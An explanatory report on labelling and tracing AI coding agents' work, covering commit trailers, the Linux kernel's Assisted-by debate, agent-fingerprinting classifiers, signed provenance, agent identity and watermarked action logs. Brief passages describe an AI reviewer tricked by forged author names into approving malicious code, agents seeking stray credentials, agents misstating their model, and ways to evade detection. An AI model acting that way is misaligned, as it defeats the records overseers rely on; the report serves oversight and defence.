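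`Co-authored-by` began as a GitHub convention for crediting a second person, and tools now use it in two opposite ways. On commits by GitHub's Copilot coding agent, the co-author is the person who assigned the task. On commits from Microsoft's VS Code editor, the person is the author and the editor can add Copilot as co-author. A search for `Co-authored-by: Copilot` would find the editor's commits but miss the agent's.

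`Agent-Logs-Url` links to the Copilot agent's session log. GitHub describes the link as permanent and meant for code review and later audits.

In the Linux kernel, a `Signed-off-by` line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Despite its name, the line is not a digital signature. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the kernel documentation, forbids agents to add it because only a human can legally make that statement. All four lines are plain text. Digitally signing the commit would protect them from later changes, but they could still have been false when written.

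### What agents add by default

Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, studied 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents, submitted between December 2024 and July 2025. The agents identified themselves in different ways:

| Agent | How the dataset recognised it | Pull requests containing the agent's name |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Its own bot account | 98% |
| Devin | Its own bot account | 98% |
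| OpenAI Codex | Its connection to GitHub, not any text | 83% |
| Cursor | Its own committer identity, in 92.5% of cases | Not reported |
| Claude Code | A "Co-Authored-By: Claude" trailer | 100% |

The figure for Claude Code is guaranteed by how the dataset was built. Claude Code commits under the developer's own account, so the dataset could include only pull requests that still had the trailer, and developers who had turned it off are missing from the table. Vendors may also have changed their defaults since July 2025.

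A default setting can also add a label where none belongs. In March 2026 VS Code gained a setting, initially off by default, that adds a line naming Copilot as co-author when a commit contains AI-generated code. In April a Microsoft product manager turned it on by default. Developers then found the line on commits they had written without Copilot, some of them with Copilot disabled, according to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*. Microsoft reversed the change. Commits from those weeks may still carry the false line, because removing it from a published commit changes the commit's hash and disrupts everyone who has a copy. A Copilot co-author line on a commit from spring 2026 is therefore weak evidence that Copilot helped write it.

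### Credit, responsibility or disclosure

Developers were annoyed partly because "co-author" sounds like credit. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts several hundred open-source projects, addresses this in an unofficial draft, *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*. The draft recommends naming the human as author even if AI drafted parts of the code, as long as the human made the substantive creative choices. It cites a 2025 US appeals court decision that only natural persons can be authors.

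Apache's draft still accepts `Co-authored-by: Claude`, as long as everyone reads it as a record of where the code came from and not as a legal claim. It also mentions a proposed trailer, `ai-assisted-by`, which would avoid the ambiguity. Because projects may choose any of these conventions, a researcher can't count AI-assisted Apache commits by searching for a single line.

The Linux kernel's main rule on AI-generated code is that the person who submits a patch (a proposed change, usually sent by email) must review all the AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads it, argues that developers need to understand what they submit, whichever tools they used. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) describes patches he posted in October 2026 that Claude Code had written under his direction.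 Reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of parallel operations. Under the kernel's rules, Torvalds was responsible for that bug whether or not the patches were labeled.

Other projects refuse AI-written contributions altogether. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted them because of poor quality and concerns about copyright and licensing, although she gives no count. A ban makes labels less informative, because patches labelled as AI-written will be rejected and the AI-written patches that get in will mostly be unlabelled.

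### Why the kernel gave up its tag

The kernel's `Assisted-by` tag originally named the tool and the model version, as in `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`. In July 2026, kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to `Assisted-by: LLM`. Brauner objected that naming models gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and added little useful information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated the proposal and mentioned that at least one maintainer (a developer who decides which patches to accept) was already removing the tags. The kernel adopted the shorter form, as an earlier version of its guidance confirms, so the tag no longer recorded which model was involved.

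Several developers wanted the tag to describe what the AI had done. Konstantin Ryabitsev had taught an agent to write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. Hildenbrand (2026), in a mailing-list reply, discussed comments ranging from "translate commit message" to an admission that the AI did everything and the submitter understood none of it. Brauner preferred to drop the kernel-wide rule and let each subsystem (a part of the kernel with its own maintainers) make its own rule.

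Another proposal that summer was to abolish the tag. Its supporters argued that the data were flawed and that nobody had explained what they were for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* that the tag was already useful for many patches in his subsystems. Two other participants used the information to decide how to review a patch, though one of them needed it only when the patch arrived and would accept it in any readable form. Someone also asked how much AI help should require the tag, since an unreviewed patch written from one prompt would get the same label as a carefully checked one.

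The maintainers decided to drop the requirement at their summit in Prague on 8 October 2026. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports the figures behind the proposal. About 10% of the 18,533 non-merge commits to Linux 7.3, up to its seventh release candidate, had the tag, although developers believed AI use was much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the tag out on purpose. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the requirement. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, still thought clear expectations were worth having even if some people ignored them.

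Linux kernel documentation no longer mentions the tag. According to an account quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, but they agreed that contributors should explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. This suits reviewers, who read the cover letter first, but somebody investigating a fault two years later would have to search the mailing-list archive, because Git doesn't normally store cover letters with the commits.

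LPAR, a blog critical of the decision, objects that nobody will be able to easily tell whether AI-generated code introduced a serious defect. The objection has some force, since investigators could learn something from a tagged commit, but they could learn very little from an untagged one because so many contributors left the tag out. The tag was also likely to become less useful as AI use spread. Posch reports that kernel developers now have funding to use Meta's models to review patches and to write and edit commit messages. If that becomes routine, almost every commit could qualify for the tag.

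LPAR also argues that a project might struggle to enforce its licence if it can't identify which parts people wrote, because the US Copyright Office tells applicants to claim only those parts. The blog acknowledges that the law is unsettled. The tag would not have helped much anyway, because it marked whole commits rather than the lines the AI had written.

### Records for single lines

Cursor's Agent Trace format and the Git AI tool record AI involvement line by line. This matters when a person and an agent edit the same file in one commit.

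An Agent Trace record must contain a version number, an ID, a time and a list of files with line ranges. The model, the link to the conversation and the commit are optional. The shortest valid example in Cursor's specification records only that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of one file. Line numbers shift whenever somebody inserts a line above, so a record that doesn't identify the commit soon becomes useless.

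To find out who wrote a line, a developer runs Git's blame command, which finds the commit that last changed it. The developer then looks up the trace for that commit and checks which range includes the line. If an automatic formatter has since re-indented a line such as `timeout: 3`, blame will usually point to the formatting commit, and the developer has to look further back for the agent's commit.

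An optional hash of the lines helps a tool recognise them after they have moved. The hash in Cursor's example is only 32 bits long and comes from MurmurHash3, a function built for speed, not security. Short lines are also a problem, because a line like `timeout: 3` has the same hash in every file, whoever typed it.

Git AI is an open-source extension to Git. When a supported agent edits a file, a hook (a small program that runs automatically) reports which lines the agent wrote and in which session. After the commit, Git AI attaches a Git note, a separate record that leaves the commit's hash unchanged. The note lists the files, line ranges and sessions, along with the agent, the model and a link to the transcript. Git AI's version of `git blame` then shows the session beside each line.

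Git AI keeps the transcripts outside the repository, partly so that secrets in them don't leak into Git. Teams can use a shared store with access controls, but if a developer works alone, the transcripts stay on their computer. An investigator might therefore find the right session number in seconds but be unable to read the session without access to a former colleague's laptop.

Developers often rearrange commits before merging them. A rebase replays commits on top of a newer version of the code, which gives each one a new hash. A squash combines several commits into one.

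| Event | Trailer | Agent Trace | Git AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebase | Normally stays in the message | Each tool must handle it; a record tied to the old Git hash no longer matches | Moves the record automatically |
| Squash | Depends on who or what writes the combined message | Each tool must handle it | Moves the record automatically |
| Copy and paste | Stays with the old commit | The optional hash can match an exact copy | Not among the operations it lists |

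If a trailer survives a squash, it covers all the combined lines, including those that people wrote. Git AI avoids this when it runs on the machine where the squash happens. If someone squashes a pull request on GitHub's website, the extension on their computer can't detect the operation, so the team would need another way to transfer the record.

Both formats depend on tools reporting accurately. Git AI is designed to rely on agents to report the lines they write, rather than to detect AI-written code. If a developer copies a function from a chat window into the editor, no agent reports it, so it presumably counts as human work. Anyone with permission to change the notes can also alter the record without changing the commit.

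### Forged names

Developers can set the author name and email address on a commit to anything they like, and GitHub uses these details to link the commit to a user's profile. Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers can exploit this to make a commit look like someone else's.

In an April 2026 demonstration by the firm Manifold Security, an AI reviewer that used Claude approved malicious code because the commit appeared to come from a trusted developer, SC Media reported. The reviewer's workflow automatically approved requests from "recognized industry legends". The demonstration is therefore strong evidence against approving code based on its author's name, but weaker evidence about AI reviewers without such a rule.

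AI labels are easy to fake or delete, so they are safer as a reason to add checks than as a reason to skip them. If a team gave unlabelled commits a lighter review, for example, people would have an incentive to delete labels.

### How much agent work has no label?

Nobody can measure from labels alone how much AI-assisted work is unlabeled, and the few other estimates vary widely. At the London startup that Manji studied, 65% of agents' pull requests had no explicit marker, compared with 72% in the study of infrastructure code. The kernel's figure is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many of the 90% of commits without a tag involved AI.

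Ghaleb looked for agent work in 6,618 pull requests that were labeled as human in the dataset because of the account that submitted them. Of these, 334 (5%) contained explicit signs of AI use, such as a trailer naming a tool or a link to an agent session. Labeling by account therefore missed AI use that contributors had disclosed.

Ghaleb then removed all such signs and ran a classifier on the remaining features. It rated 693 pull requests (10.5%) as more likely to be an agent's work than a person's. Ghaleb treats this as an upper bound, but it may be too low. Only about 130 of the 693 (18.8%) had originally contained an explicit sign, so the classifier missed about 200 of the 334 pull requests that openly mentioned AI. People may have written the descriptions for some of the missed ones themselves. The classifier may also have learned to label some agents' work as human, because its "human"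 training examples included some.

### Recognising an agent without its label

An agent's writing style can identify it even after somebody strips the label. Ghaleb removed trailers, tool links, standard templates and the agents' names, then trained a classifier to tell the five agents apart.

Ghaleb measured the results with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the classifier's attributions to an agent that are right, and recall (R) is the share of that agent's pull requests that it finds:

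F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a classifier attributes 100 pull requests to Devin and is right about 90 of them, out of 120 that Devin actually wrote. Its precision is 90%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is about 0.82; a perfect classifier would have an F1 of 1. The scores below are averages across agents, weighted by each agent's number of pull requests. The sample limited the agents with the most pull requests to 2,500 each.

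| What the classifier used | F1, which of five agents |
|---|---|
| Title and description | 0.825 |
| Commit messages | 0.771 |
| Title, description and commit messages | 0.890 |
| Code changes alone | 0.589 |

Random guessing in proportion to the sample would score about 0.24, so the code contains some information about which agent wrote it. But adding the code to the text barely helped, and three other ways of representing the code did no better. Agents evidently differ more in how they describe their changes than in how they write code. In the sample, 97% of Copilot's pull requests opened with a commit called "Initial plan". Codex's commit messages had a median length of 35 characters, compared with 231 for Claude Code's, excluding the trailer.

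Removing the labels therefore did little to hide most agents. On the full dataset, where two thirds of the pull requests came from Codex, the weighted F1 for identifying agents from text fell only from 0.973 to 0.947. Claude Code was the exception, with its score falling from 0.717 to 0.446, though there were only 458 examples. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), an earlier study, had reported an F1 of 97.2% on the same pull requests. It listed multi-line commits as Codex's most distinctive feature, whereas Ghaleb found that Codex stands out for its brevity. Ghaleb explains that a classifier can rely on a feature because an agent rarely shows it, and that a trailer left in the text can make a one-line message look longer.

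Telling agents from people is harder but more useful to a maintainer. With equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.85 from the title and description and 0.65 from code alone. Its F1 from the title and description was 0.81 when it was trained and tested on different repositories, all of which had both kinds of pull request.

Even a classifier that scores 0.85 would wrongly flag many human pull requests in projects where agent work is rare. If its precision and recall are both 85% in the balanced test, it wrongly flags 15% of human pull requests. In a project with 100 unlabelled agent pull requests and 900 human ones, it would correctly flag 85 and wrongly flag 135. A maintainer could use such a flag as a reason to ask the contributor about AI use, but not as a reason to reject a patch.

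The method is also easy to evade. Ghaleb points out that a developer could tell the agent to write in a plain, human style, and a developer who writes the description and commit messages personally leaves only the code to analyse. These tests covered whole pull requests, so they don't show whether anyone could recognise the agent behind a single changed setting such as `timeout: 3`.

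## What do signed build and source records prove about an agent's work?

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the data and that nobody has changed it since. Companies already use such signatures to check that the programs they release were built from the code in their repositories. The same tools can record which agent made a change, which model it used and who approved it, but a signature doesn't prove that the record is accurate. Current standards also have no agreed format for most of this information.

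### From commit to release

Suppose the web service in the timeout example ships as a container image, a package that holds the program and everything it needs to run. A hosted build platform fetches the commit with `timeout: 3`, builds the image and computes its hash. It then writes an in-toto statement. The statement's subject is the image, identified by its hash, and its predicate records the repository, the commit and the build process. The `_type` field gives the version of the format, and `predicateType` gives the kind of claim. The platform signs the statement and stores it with the image.

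Before release, a deployment tool computes the hash of the image it is about to start and compares it with the hash in the statement. It also verifies the signature and checks that the signer and repository are the ones the company expects. If an attacker has replaced the image since the build, the hashes won't match. If the attacker has also written a new statement to match the replacement, the signature won't come from the expected signer.

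A signing key that a company keeps for years may leak, so Sigstore, an open-source signing system, uses short-lived certificates. The signer logs in through an identity provider and receives a certificate that links a temporary key to the signer's identity. Sigstore records the signature in a public log called Rekor, so a verifier can later confirm that the signer used the key before the certificate expired.

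An automated build can sign under the identity of its own workflow, the script that defines the build. *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*, a developer guide from Attested Delivery, shows how to do this on GitHub. The verifier can then accept only signatures from the company's release workflow, whose identity nobody can imitate by editing a commit message.

A software bill of materials lists a product's components. SLSA compares it to the ingredients label on food, and compares its own guidelines to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label credible. The timeout edit adds no component, so it would not change the list.

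### SLSA's levels

SLSA groups its requirements into tracks, each with several levels. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a source track to the existing build track (SLSA, 2025). The table summarises SLSA's *Build* and *Source* tracks.

| Level | Main requirement | Use in the timeout case |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the build happened, possibly unsigned | Shows which commit the release came from, but is easy to forge |
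| Build 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Exposes a release that someone swapped after the build |
| Build 3 | Build steps can't reach the signing key or affect other builds | Stops a malicious build step from signing a false record |
| Source 1 | Version control | Gives the edit its own commit |
| Source 2 | Permanent history and a record for each new version | Shows when the setting changed and from which account |
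| Source 3 | The platform enforces the company's own rules | Can show that tests had to pass before the merge |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | Shows that two people's accounts agreed to the edit |

None of these levels guarantees that a change is sensible. SLSA says it doesn't cover code quality, and *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of slides by practitioners, lists malicious source code that goes through a proper build as a problem SLSA does not solve alone. If two reviewers overlooked the slow database, the three-second timeout could still reach customers with flawless records at the highest level of both tracks.

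Agents also complicate Source Level 4. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human the organisation authorises to propose and approve changes. If an agent submits the timeout edit under its own account, two people have to approve it. If the agent uses the account of Ana Silva, the developer who assigned the task, only one other person has to approve it, because the edit appears to come from Ana and she counts as the first person. At the startup in Manji's study, agent sessions submitted approvals from the technical lead's account, and a system that counts accounts would have treated each one as a human's approval.

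SLSA allows organisations to permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review if no single person can influence its identity or code. SLSA's example is Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to libraries. A coding agent might technically meet this rule, since its users usually can't change its program, but one person's instructions can still determine what it writes.

### An attestation for the timeout commit

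A company that wanted to record the agent's part in the edit could sign a statement like this one:

```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement, version 1>",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "timeout commit",
    "digest": {"gitCommit": "7c1e..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "<the company's own format>",
  "predicate": {
    "repository": "example-company/web-service",
    "agent": "coding-agent-17",
    "model": "example-model-4.2",
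    "session": "run-20931",
    "requestedBy": "Ana Silva",
    "approvedBy": "Ben Okoro"
  }
}
```

The signature goes in an envelope around the statement. in-toto defines the format down to the `predicate` field, and the company has to choose the names of the fields inside it. SLSA covers some of the same information but deliberately leaves the format of detailed source records to each code-hosting platform. One of its examples is a record of the people and programs involved in a change, but SLSA still marks that record as "TBD" (to be decided).

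| Information | Do current standards provide it? | Who could vouch for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commit hash | Yes, in in-toto's `subject` | Anyone with the repository can recompute it |
| Repository | Yes, in SLSA's summary of a version's level | The code-hosting platform |
| Agent identity | Partly: SLSA requires a record of who made each change, but sets no format | The platform, if the agent has its own account |
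| Model version | No, this needs an extension | The service that runs the model |
| Session | No, this needs an extension | The software that runs the agent |
| Person who assigned the task | No, this needs an extension | The system that holds the task list |
| Approving person | Partly: SLSA mentions a code-review record, but sets no format | The platform, for the account that approved |

Small projects have begun to fill the gaps. *Predicate Specification* (2026), a draft, defines a predicate that records whether each commit is human, AI-assisted or autonomous, along with the model, the agent's instructions and whether a person approved the result. Patchwork, a small tool, can attach a signed statement about the agent's session to each commit as a Git note, but this is off by default while the format is still changing.

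The two formats use different names and structures, so a customer could check the signature on either statement but would need separate software to interpret each. Anyone can propose a new predicate type to in-toto, and its maintainers vet a common set, so agreeing on a shared format seems a bigger obstacle than the cryptography.

Attested Delivery suggests using SLSA's existing build record instead. During the build, a script copies the `Assisted-by` labels from the new commits into a company-specific field, which the build platform signs with the rest of the record. This would help an investigator trace a faulty release back to the labels on its commits. But the signature covers only a copy of the labels, and the originals are unsigned, so if a developer deleted them before the build, the platform will sign an empty list, which could look like evidence that no AI was involved.

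### What a signature leaves open

*Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a format for signed commit trailers. Morrison concludes that a valid signature helps to establish who is answerable for a commit, but not what happened when someone made it. The signature doesn't prove that the signer wrote or reviewed the content, that a named agent or model took part, or that an agent stayed within its authority.

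A signature is still useful for tracing false claims. If Ana signs a commit with a false model name in its message, the false claim can be traced to her, whereas anyone could have written the message in an unsigned commit.

Claims about builds are easier to check than claims about agents. Someone who doubts a build record can sometimes rerun the build and compare the hashes. Rerunning an agent's session doesn't provide the same check, because the same prompt may produce different code each time, according to TODO Group (2026), a network of companies' open-source offices. Without a transcript of the session, nobody can test the claim later.

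It therefore matters who signs which part. Build Level 3 keeps the signing key away from the build steps, and an agent should likewise have no access to the key that signs records about its work. Several statements can refer to the same commit hash, so the code-hosting platform could sign one recording the account and the approval, and the service that runs the agent could sign another recording the model and the session. If the agent then misstated its model in a commit message, the message would contradict a record the agent could not alter.

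OpenFab, an experimental open-source project that TODO Group describes, builds some of this into the workflow. It turns a request into a specification with automatic checks, has the code written, runs the checks and signs a record if they pass. A set number of people must then approve the change, and nobody can merge it alone. In the timeout case, the signed record would be only as useful as the checks, and a check run against a fast test database would pass.

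### When the record names the developer

If an agent works through a developer's account, as Claude Code does, even a carefully signed record will name the developer. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that giving agents personal or company credentials has quickly become common. It warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show that a particular person did something and can't credibly deny it. Ana could truthfully say that the agent changed the timeout, but a colleague who had made the same mistake by hand could falsely say the same, and the records would look alike.

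NIST would give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and link them to the person or system that operates it. The record could then name `coding-agent-17`, acting for Ana Silva. Companies can build much of this with existing protocols. SPIFFE gives a running program an identity that other systems can check, and OAuth 2.0 lets a person grant a program limited access without handing over a password. Newer specifications extend these protocols. Transaction Tokens, for example, would pass details of the original permission along a chain of people and agents, so that a subagent gets no more authority than the agent that started it.

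The credentials also need to expire quickly. Many agents use a fixed API key, which does not prove who is using it, because anyone who obtains the key can use it. NIST notes that people often leave such keys in configuration files, notes and logs, which agents routinely read and write. In September 2026, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the credentials that programs present to each other (unrelated to the tokens in which a model writes).

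The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity for each agent, linked to claims that others can verify, such as a signature on its current code and model. Other systems would check both at every critical operation. These checks would be better evidence of the model version in the timeout record than the agent's own statement. If the model runs on a provider's servers, though, the customer would still have to trust the provider about which version answered.

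Giving an agent a separate identity achieves little if it can also use the developer's. An agent on a laptop may be able to read its owner's keys. NIST warns that agents may look for stray credentials to gain more access, and suggests running local agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. Morrison recommends keeping signing keys in a separate program or a hardware device, because scripts that run at commit time often have the same access as everything else the developer runs.

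Approval is harder to secure because people start clicking "allow" without reading when agents ask for permission too often. NIST says this defeats the accountability that the requests were supposed to create. The `approvedBy` field would then correctly name Ben Okoro as the approver, even though he hadn't looked at the change.

No finished NIST standard covers agent identity yet. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) opened the discussion in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration project. NIST followed with a post in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), and NCCoE was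 still inviting comments in November.

### Rebasing, squashing and the tree hash

Git computes a commit's hash from its files, the previous commit, the author, the dates and the message, so a rebase or a squash produces a new hash even if every file stays the same. An attestation tied to the old hash doesn't match the new commit, and the old commit's Git signature doesn't carry over.

Morrison's format signs the tree hash, which Git computes from the files alone, instead of the commit hash. This also avoids making the signature cover itself, since it is stored in the commit message, which is part of the commit hash. Morrison presents the tree hash as a way to preserve attribution through rebases and squashes. But the tree hash covers every file in the repository, so it survives a rebase or squash only if the resulting files are identical.

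| Event | Commit hash | Tree hash |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody rewords the commit message | Changes | Stays the same |
| Rebase onto a commit with the same files as before | Changes | Stays the same |
| Rebase onto colleagues' new work | Changes | Changes |
| Squash of three commits, with nothing new on the main branch | Changes | Matches the last of the three |
| Squash after colleagues have changed other files | Changes | Changes |

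If a colleague corrects a typo in the documentation while the agent is working on the timeout, a rebase will combine the two changes and the signature on the agent's version will fail, even though the YAML file is exactly as the agent left it. This would happen often in a busy repository, because developers usually rebase to pick up other people's work.

The tree hash also protects less. It leaves out the commit message, so somebody could change the model named there without breaking the signature. Morrison accepts that the scheme cannot distinguish two commits with the same files but different histories. An optional entry in a separate log would tie the signature to one commit, but Morrison has not yet specified that log.

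A merge tool that squashes commits has to copy each contributor's trailers into the new commit. If it doesn't, a change by several people will appear to come from one. Morrison wants tools to refuse a squash that would lose trailers.

The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed it, and it expires on 10 February 2027. It depends on a naming scheme that Morrison defines in another draft, so a team that adopted it now would be relying on two unfinished proposals.

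in-toto can already do something similar. It treats two sets of hashes as a match if any one hash agrees, and SLSA's summary attestations may list a tree hash beside the commit hash. A statement with both would still match after somebody reworded the commit message. That is convenient for a claim about the files, such as a test result, but riskier for Ben's approval, which would then extend to a message he had never seen.

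A simpler solution is to sign the main record when the change reaches the main branch. SLSA requires the platform to create source records at that point, and from Source Level 2 on, developers may not rewrite the branch's history. Squashing may remove the agent's earlier commits, but the platform can copy their session numbers into the final commit's record. If it doesn't, the record will still be valid, but an investigator won't be able to use it to find the session.

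### Adoption and cost

Signed records don't change the code, so unlike some watermarks they can't lower its test pass rate. But they cover only what was hashed. A commit hash covers the code, configuration and commit message. The pull request description is stored separately on the hosting platform and would need its own signed record.

Figures on adoption and cost are scarce, and the agent-specific formats are mostly drafts or experiments. According to SLSA, Build Level 3 usually requires significant changes to a company's build platform. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* reports that the extra time is acceptable in pipelines for container images, but that "every second becomes political" in large shared repositories, where developers rebuild their code constantly.

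Each change can still take little work to check once the system is in place. SLSA recommends that companies trust a few platforms, have security engineers examine those closely, and automate the checks on everything the platforms produce. If agents then made ten times as many commits, computers could easily produce the extra signatures, but Ben would have to spend far more time on approvals or read less of each change.

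## How can agents' messages and action logs be marked?

A signature on a commit doesn't cover the messages agents exchanged while they worked or the log of what they did. The EU's marking duty also leaves out most of this text. A company that controls the software running its agents can protect this text with a shared identifier, signed messages and a log that exposes later changes. Researchers have also hidden watermarks in the actions agents choose. These watermarks are weaker evidence, but they may help someone who has to rely on a log from a party they don't trust.

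### One identifier for the whole task

Suppose an orchestrator session gives the timeout issue to a coding agent, which starts a subagent to run the tests. The sessions and the tools they use may each keep separate logs. To connect these logs, the orchestrator creates a random identifier for the task. Every program writes the identifier in its log entries and passes it on with each request, so an investigator who finds it in one log can search for it in the others.

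Trace Context, a web standard, puts this identifier in a field called `traceparent`, along with a second identifier for the step that made the request. An investigator can use the second identifier to work out which step started which.

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A final MCP standard reserves the name `traceparent` in `_meta`, the part of a request that holds information about the request itself. Names in `_meta` normally start with a domain name, but MCP's developers made an exception because traces would break if some programs wrote `traceparent` and others wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`.

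Support is still uneven. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the official Ruby library passes the `_meta` field on unchanged but leaves developers to connect it to a tracing system. Strands Agents notes that the Python package makes this connection itself from version 2. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, reports that the MCP conventions in OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of tracing standards, are still experimental. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to agents, would use `_meta` in the same way. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each task in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has its own ID, a context ID and a history.

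A trace identifier is only a label, so a faulty or compromised agent can copy one from another task. If any program fails to pass the identifier on, it no longer links later steps to earlier ones.

### Signed messages

If the coding agent digitally signs its message "Timeout changed, tests pass, ready to merge", a third party can still check it a month later. An encrypted connection doesn't allow this because it protects the message only in transit. The signature should cover the sender, the recipient, the task identifier and the time as well as the text. Otherwise somebody could reuse a genuine "tests pass" message in another task.

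Two agents can also authenticate messages with a key they share. This is faster, but either of them could have produced any message, so it can't settle a dispute between them.

A2A supports signatures on agent cards but not on messages. An agent card is a file that describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists signatures as one of the card's fields. The signer first puts the card into a standard form so that every program computes the same hash from it, as the Agentic AI Foundation demonstrates. Signing is optional, and in AG2, a framework for building agents, a developer has to supply the signer.

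*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that a recipient who checks a card's signature still has to decide which signers to accept. A2A also relies on the connection's login to identify the sender, so a saved message doesn't prove who sent it. A team that wants such proof has to add its own message signatures.

### A log that exposes later changes

In a hash-chained log, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the hash before it:

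hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces. The table shows three entries from the timeout case, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. Somebody later edits the second entry to record a timeout of 20.

| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05, opened the settings file | a41f | a41f |
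| 2 | 14:06, changed `timeout` to 3 | 9c07 | 52be |
| 3 | 14:20, requested a merge | e83d | 10f6 |

The edited second entry no longer matches its stored hash, 9c07. If the culprit replaces 9c07 with 52be, the third entry no longer matches its own hash, e83d, because the program computed e83d from 9c07. The culprit could recompute every later hash too, but the log would then end in 10f6, and anyone who had saved e83d elsewhere would notice.

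Without the saved copy, anyone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain, or delete the last entry and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. A company could send the latest hash every minute to a system that the agents can't write to. Some designs also sign entries with a key that changes regularly and delete the old keys, so an intruder can't forge entries from before the last key change.

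A hash chain preserves any entry, true or false, so the software that executes the agent's commands should write the log, not the agent. The trace fields in MCP and the signed cards in A2A don't create such a log, so a company has to set it up separately.

### AgentMark: a number in the choice of next step

*TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's action log usually doesn't keep the exact tokens the model wrote, so a token-level watermark is mostly lost. A behavioural watermark puts the mark in the agent's choice of actions instead.

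Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, ask the agent to list its possible next steps with a probability for each. Suppose it gives 50% to searching for other uses of the timeout, 30% to editing the settings file and 20% to opening the tests. AgentMark rearranges these probabilities into groups with equally likely members:

| Group | Chance of using this group | Bits the choice can carry |
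|---|---|---|
| Search | 20% | 0 |
| Search or edit | 20% | 1 |
| Search, edit or open the tests | 60% | 1 or 2 |

A secret key and the context of the step determine the group, and the payload determines the choice within it. The agent still searches 50% of the time: 20% from the first group, 10% from the second (half of 20%) and 20% from the last (a third of 60%). The other two steps also keep their probabilities.

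A verifier with the key and the logged probabilities can repeat the process and read the embedded bits. Each embedded bit combines several payload bits, so the verifier can recover an identifier from an incomplete log if enough steps remain. Extra bits guard against false positives. With eight more bits than the payload needs, fewer than 1% of unmarked logs were mistaken for marked ones.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and ToolBench, a set of tasks that use online tools. Each ToolBench task carried only about 5 bits. A 27-bit session number with eight extra bits would need about seven such tasks, so the method is no use for identifying a single session. It is better suited to carrying an identifier that many sessions share, such as a company's number.

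The verifier also needs an accurate record of what the agent saw. When Huang and colleagues reworded these observations without changing their meaning, only 17% of steps still gave the right bits. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published test script kept each step's key fixed. In practice, rewording could change the key too, so recovery might be worse.

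### TrajMark: marks in a coding agent's log

Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about software pipelines in *TrajMark*. They tested three coding-agent frameworks with three models on issues from real Python, Java and JavaScript projects.

TrajMark stores a six-bit number, enough to distinguish 64 deployments, in an agent's choice of commands for reading files. A secret key selects about 30% of file names. When the agent first reads a file with one of these names, TrajMark may substitute another command that reads the same file. Each choice gives the verifier one equation about the number. A single run gives too few equations to recover the number, so the verifier combines those from a batch of 50 runs.

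To detect tampering, TrajMark also inserts extra read commands, called seals, after important steps such as edits and test runs. There are 12 kinds of seal, and the key and the preceding actions determine which kind belongs at each point. If somebody changes those actions, the seal has about a 1 in 12 chance of still being correct. More seals cover pairs of segments and the end of the run.

| | AgentMark | TrajMark |
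|---|---|---|
| Payload | 25–28 bits per household task; about 5 per ToolBench task | 6 bits per batch of 50 runs |
| Recovery from intact logs | All bits | The right number in 27 of 27 batches |
| Detection of a single change | Not designed for this | 95.5–100% |
| Task success without and with the mark | Household: 89.5% and 89.3%, or 96.8% and 97.5% on unfamiliar tasks; ToolBench: 59.9% and 59.7% | 26.3% and 26.9% |

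None of these differences in task success is convincing evidence of harm or benefit. With TrajMark, success rose in five of the nine combinations of framework and model and fell in the other four. The seals make runs longer, by about seven actions (22%) in one framework.

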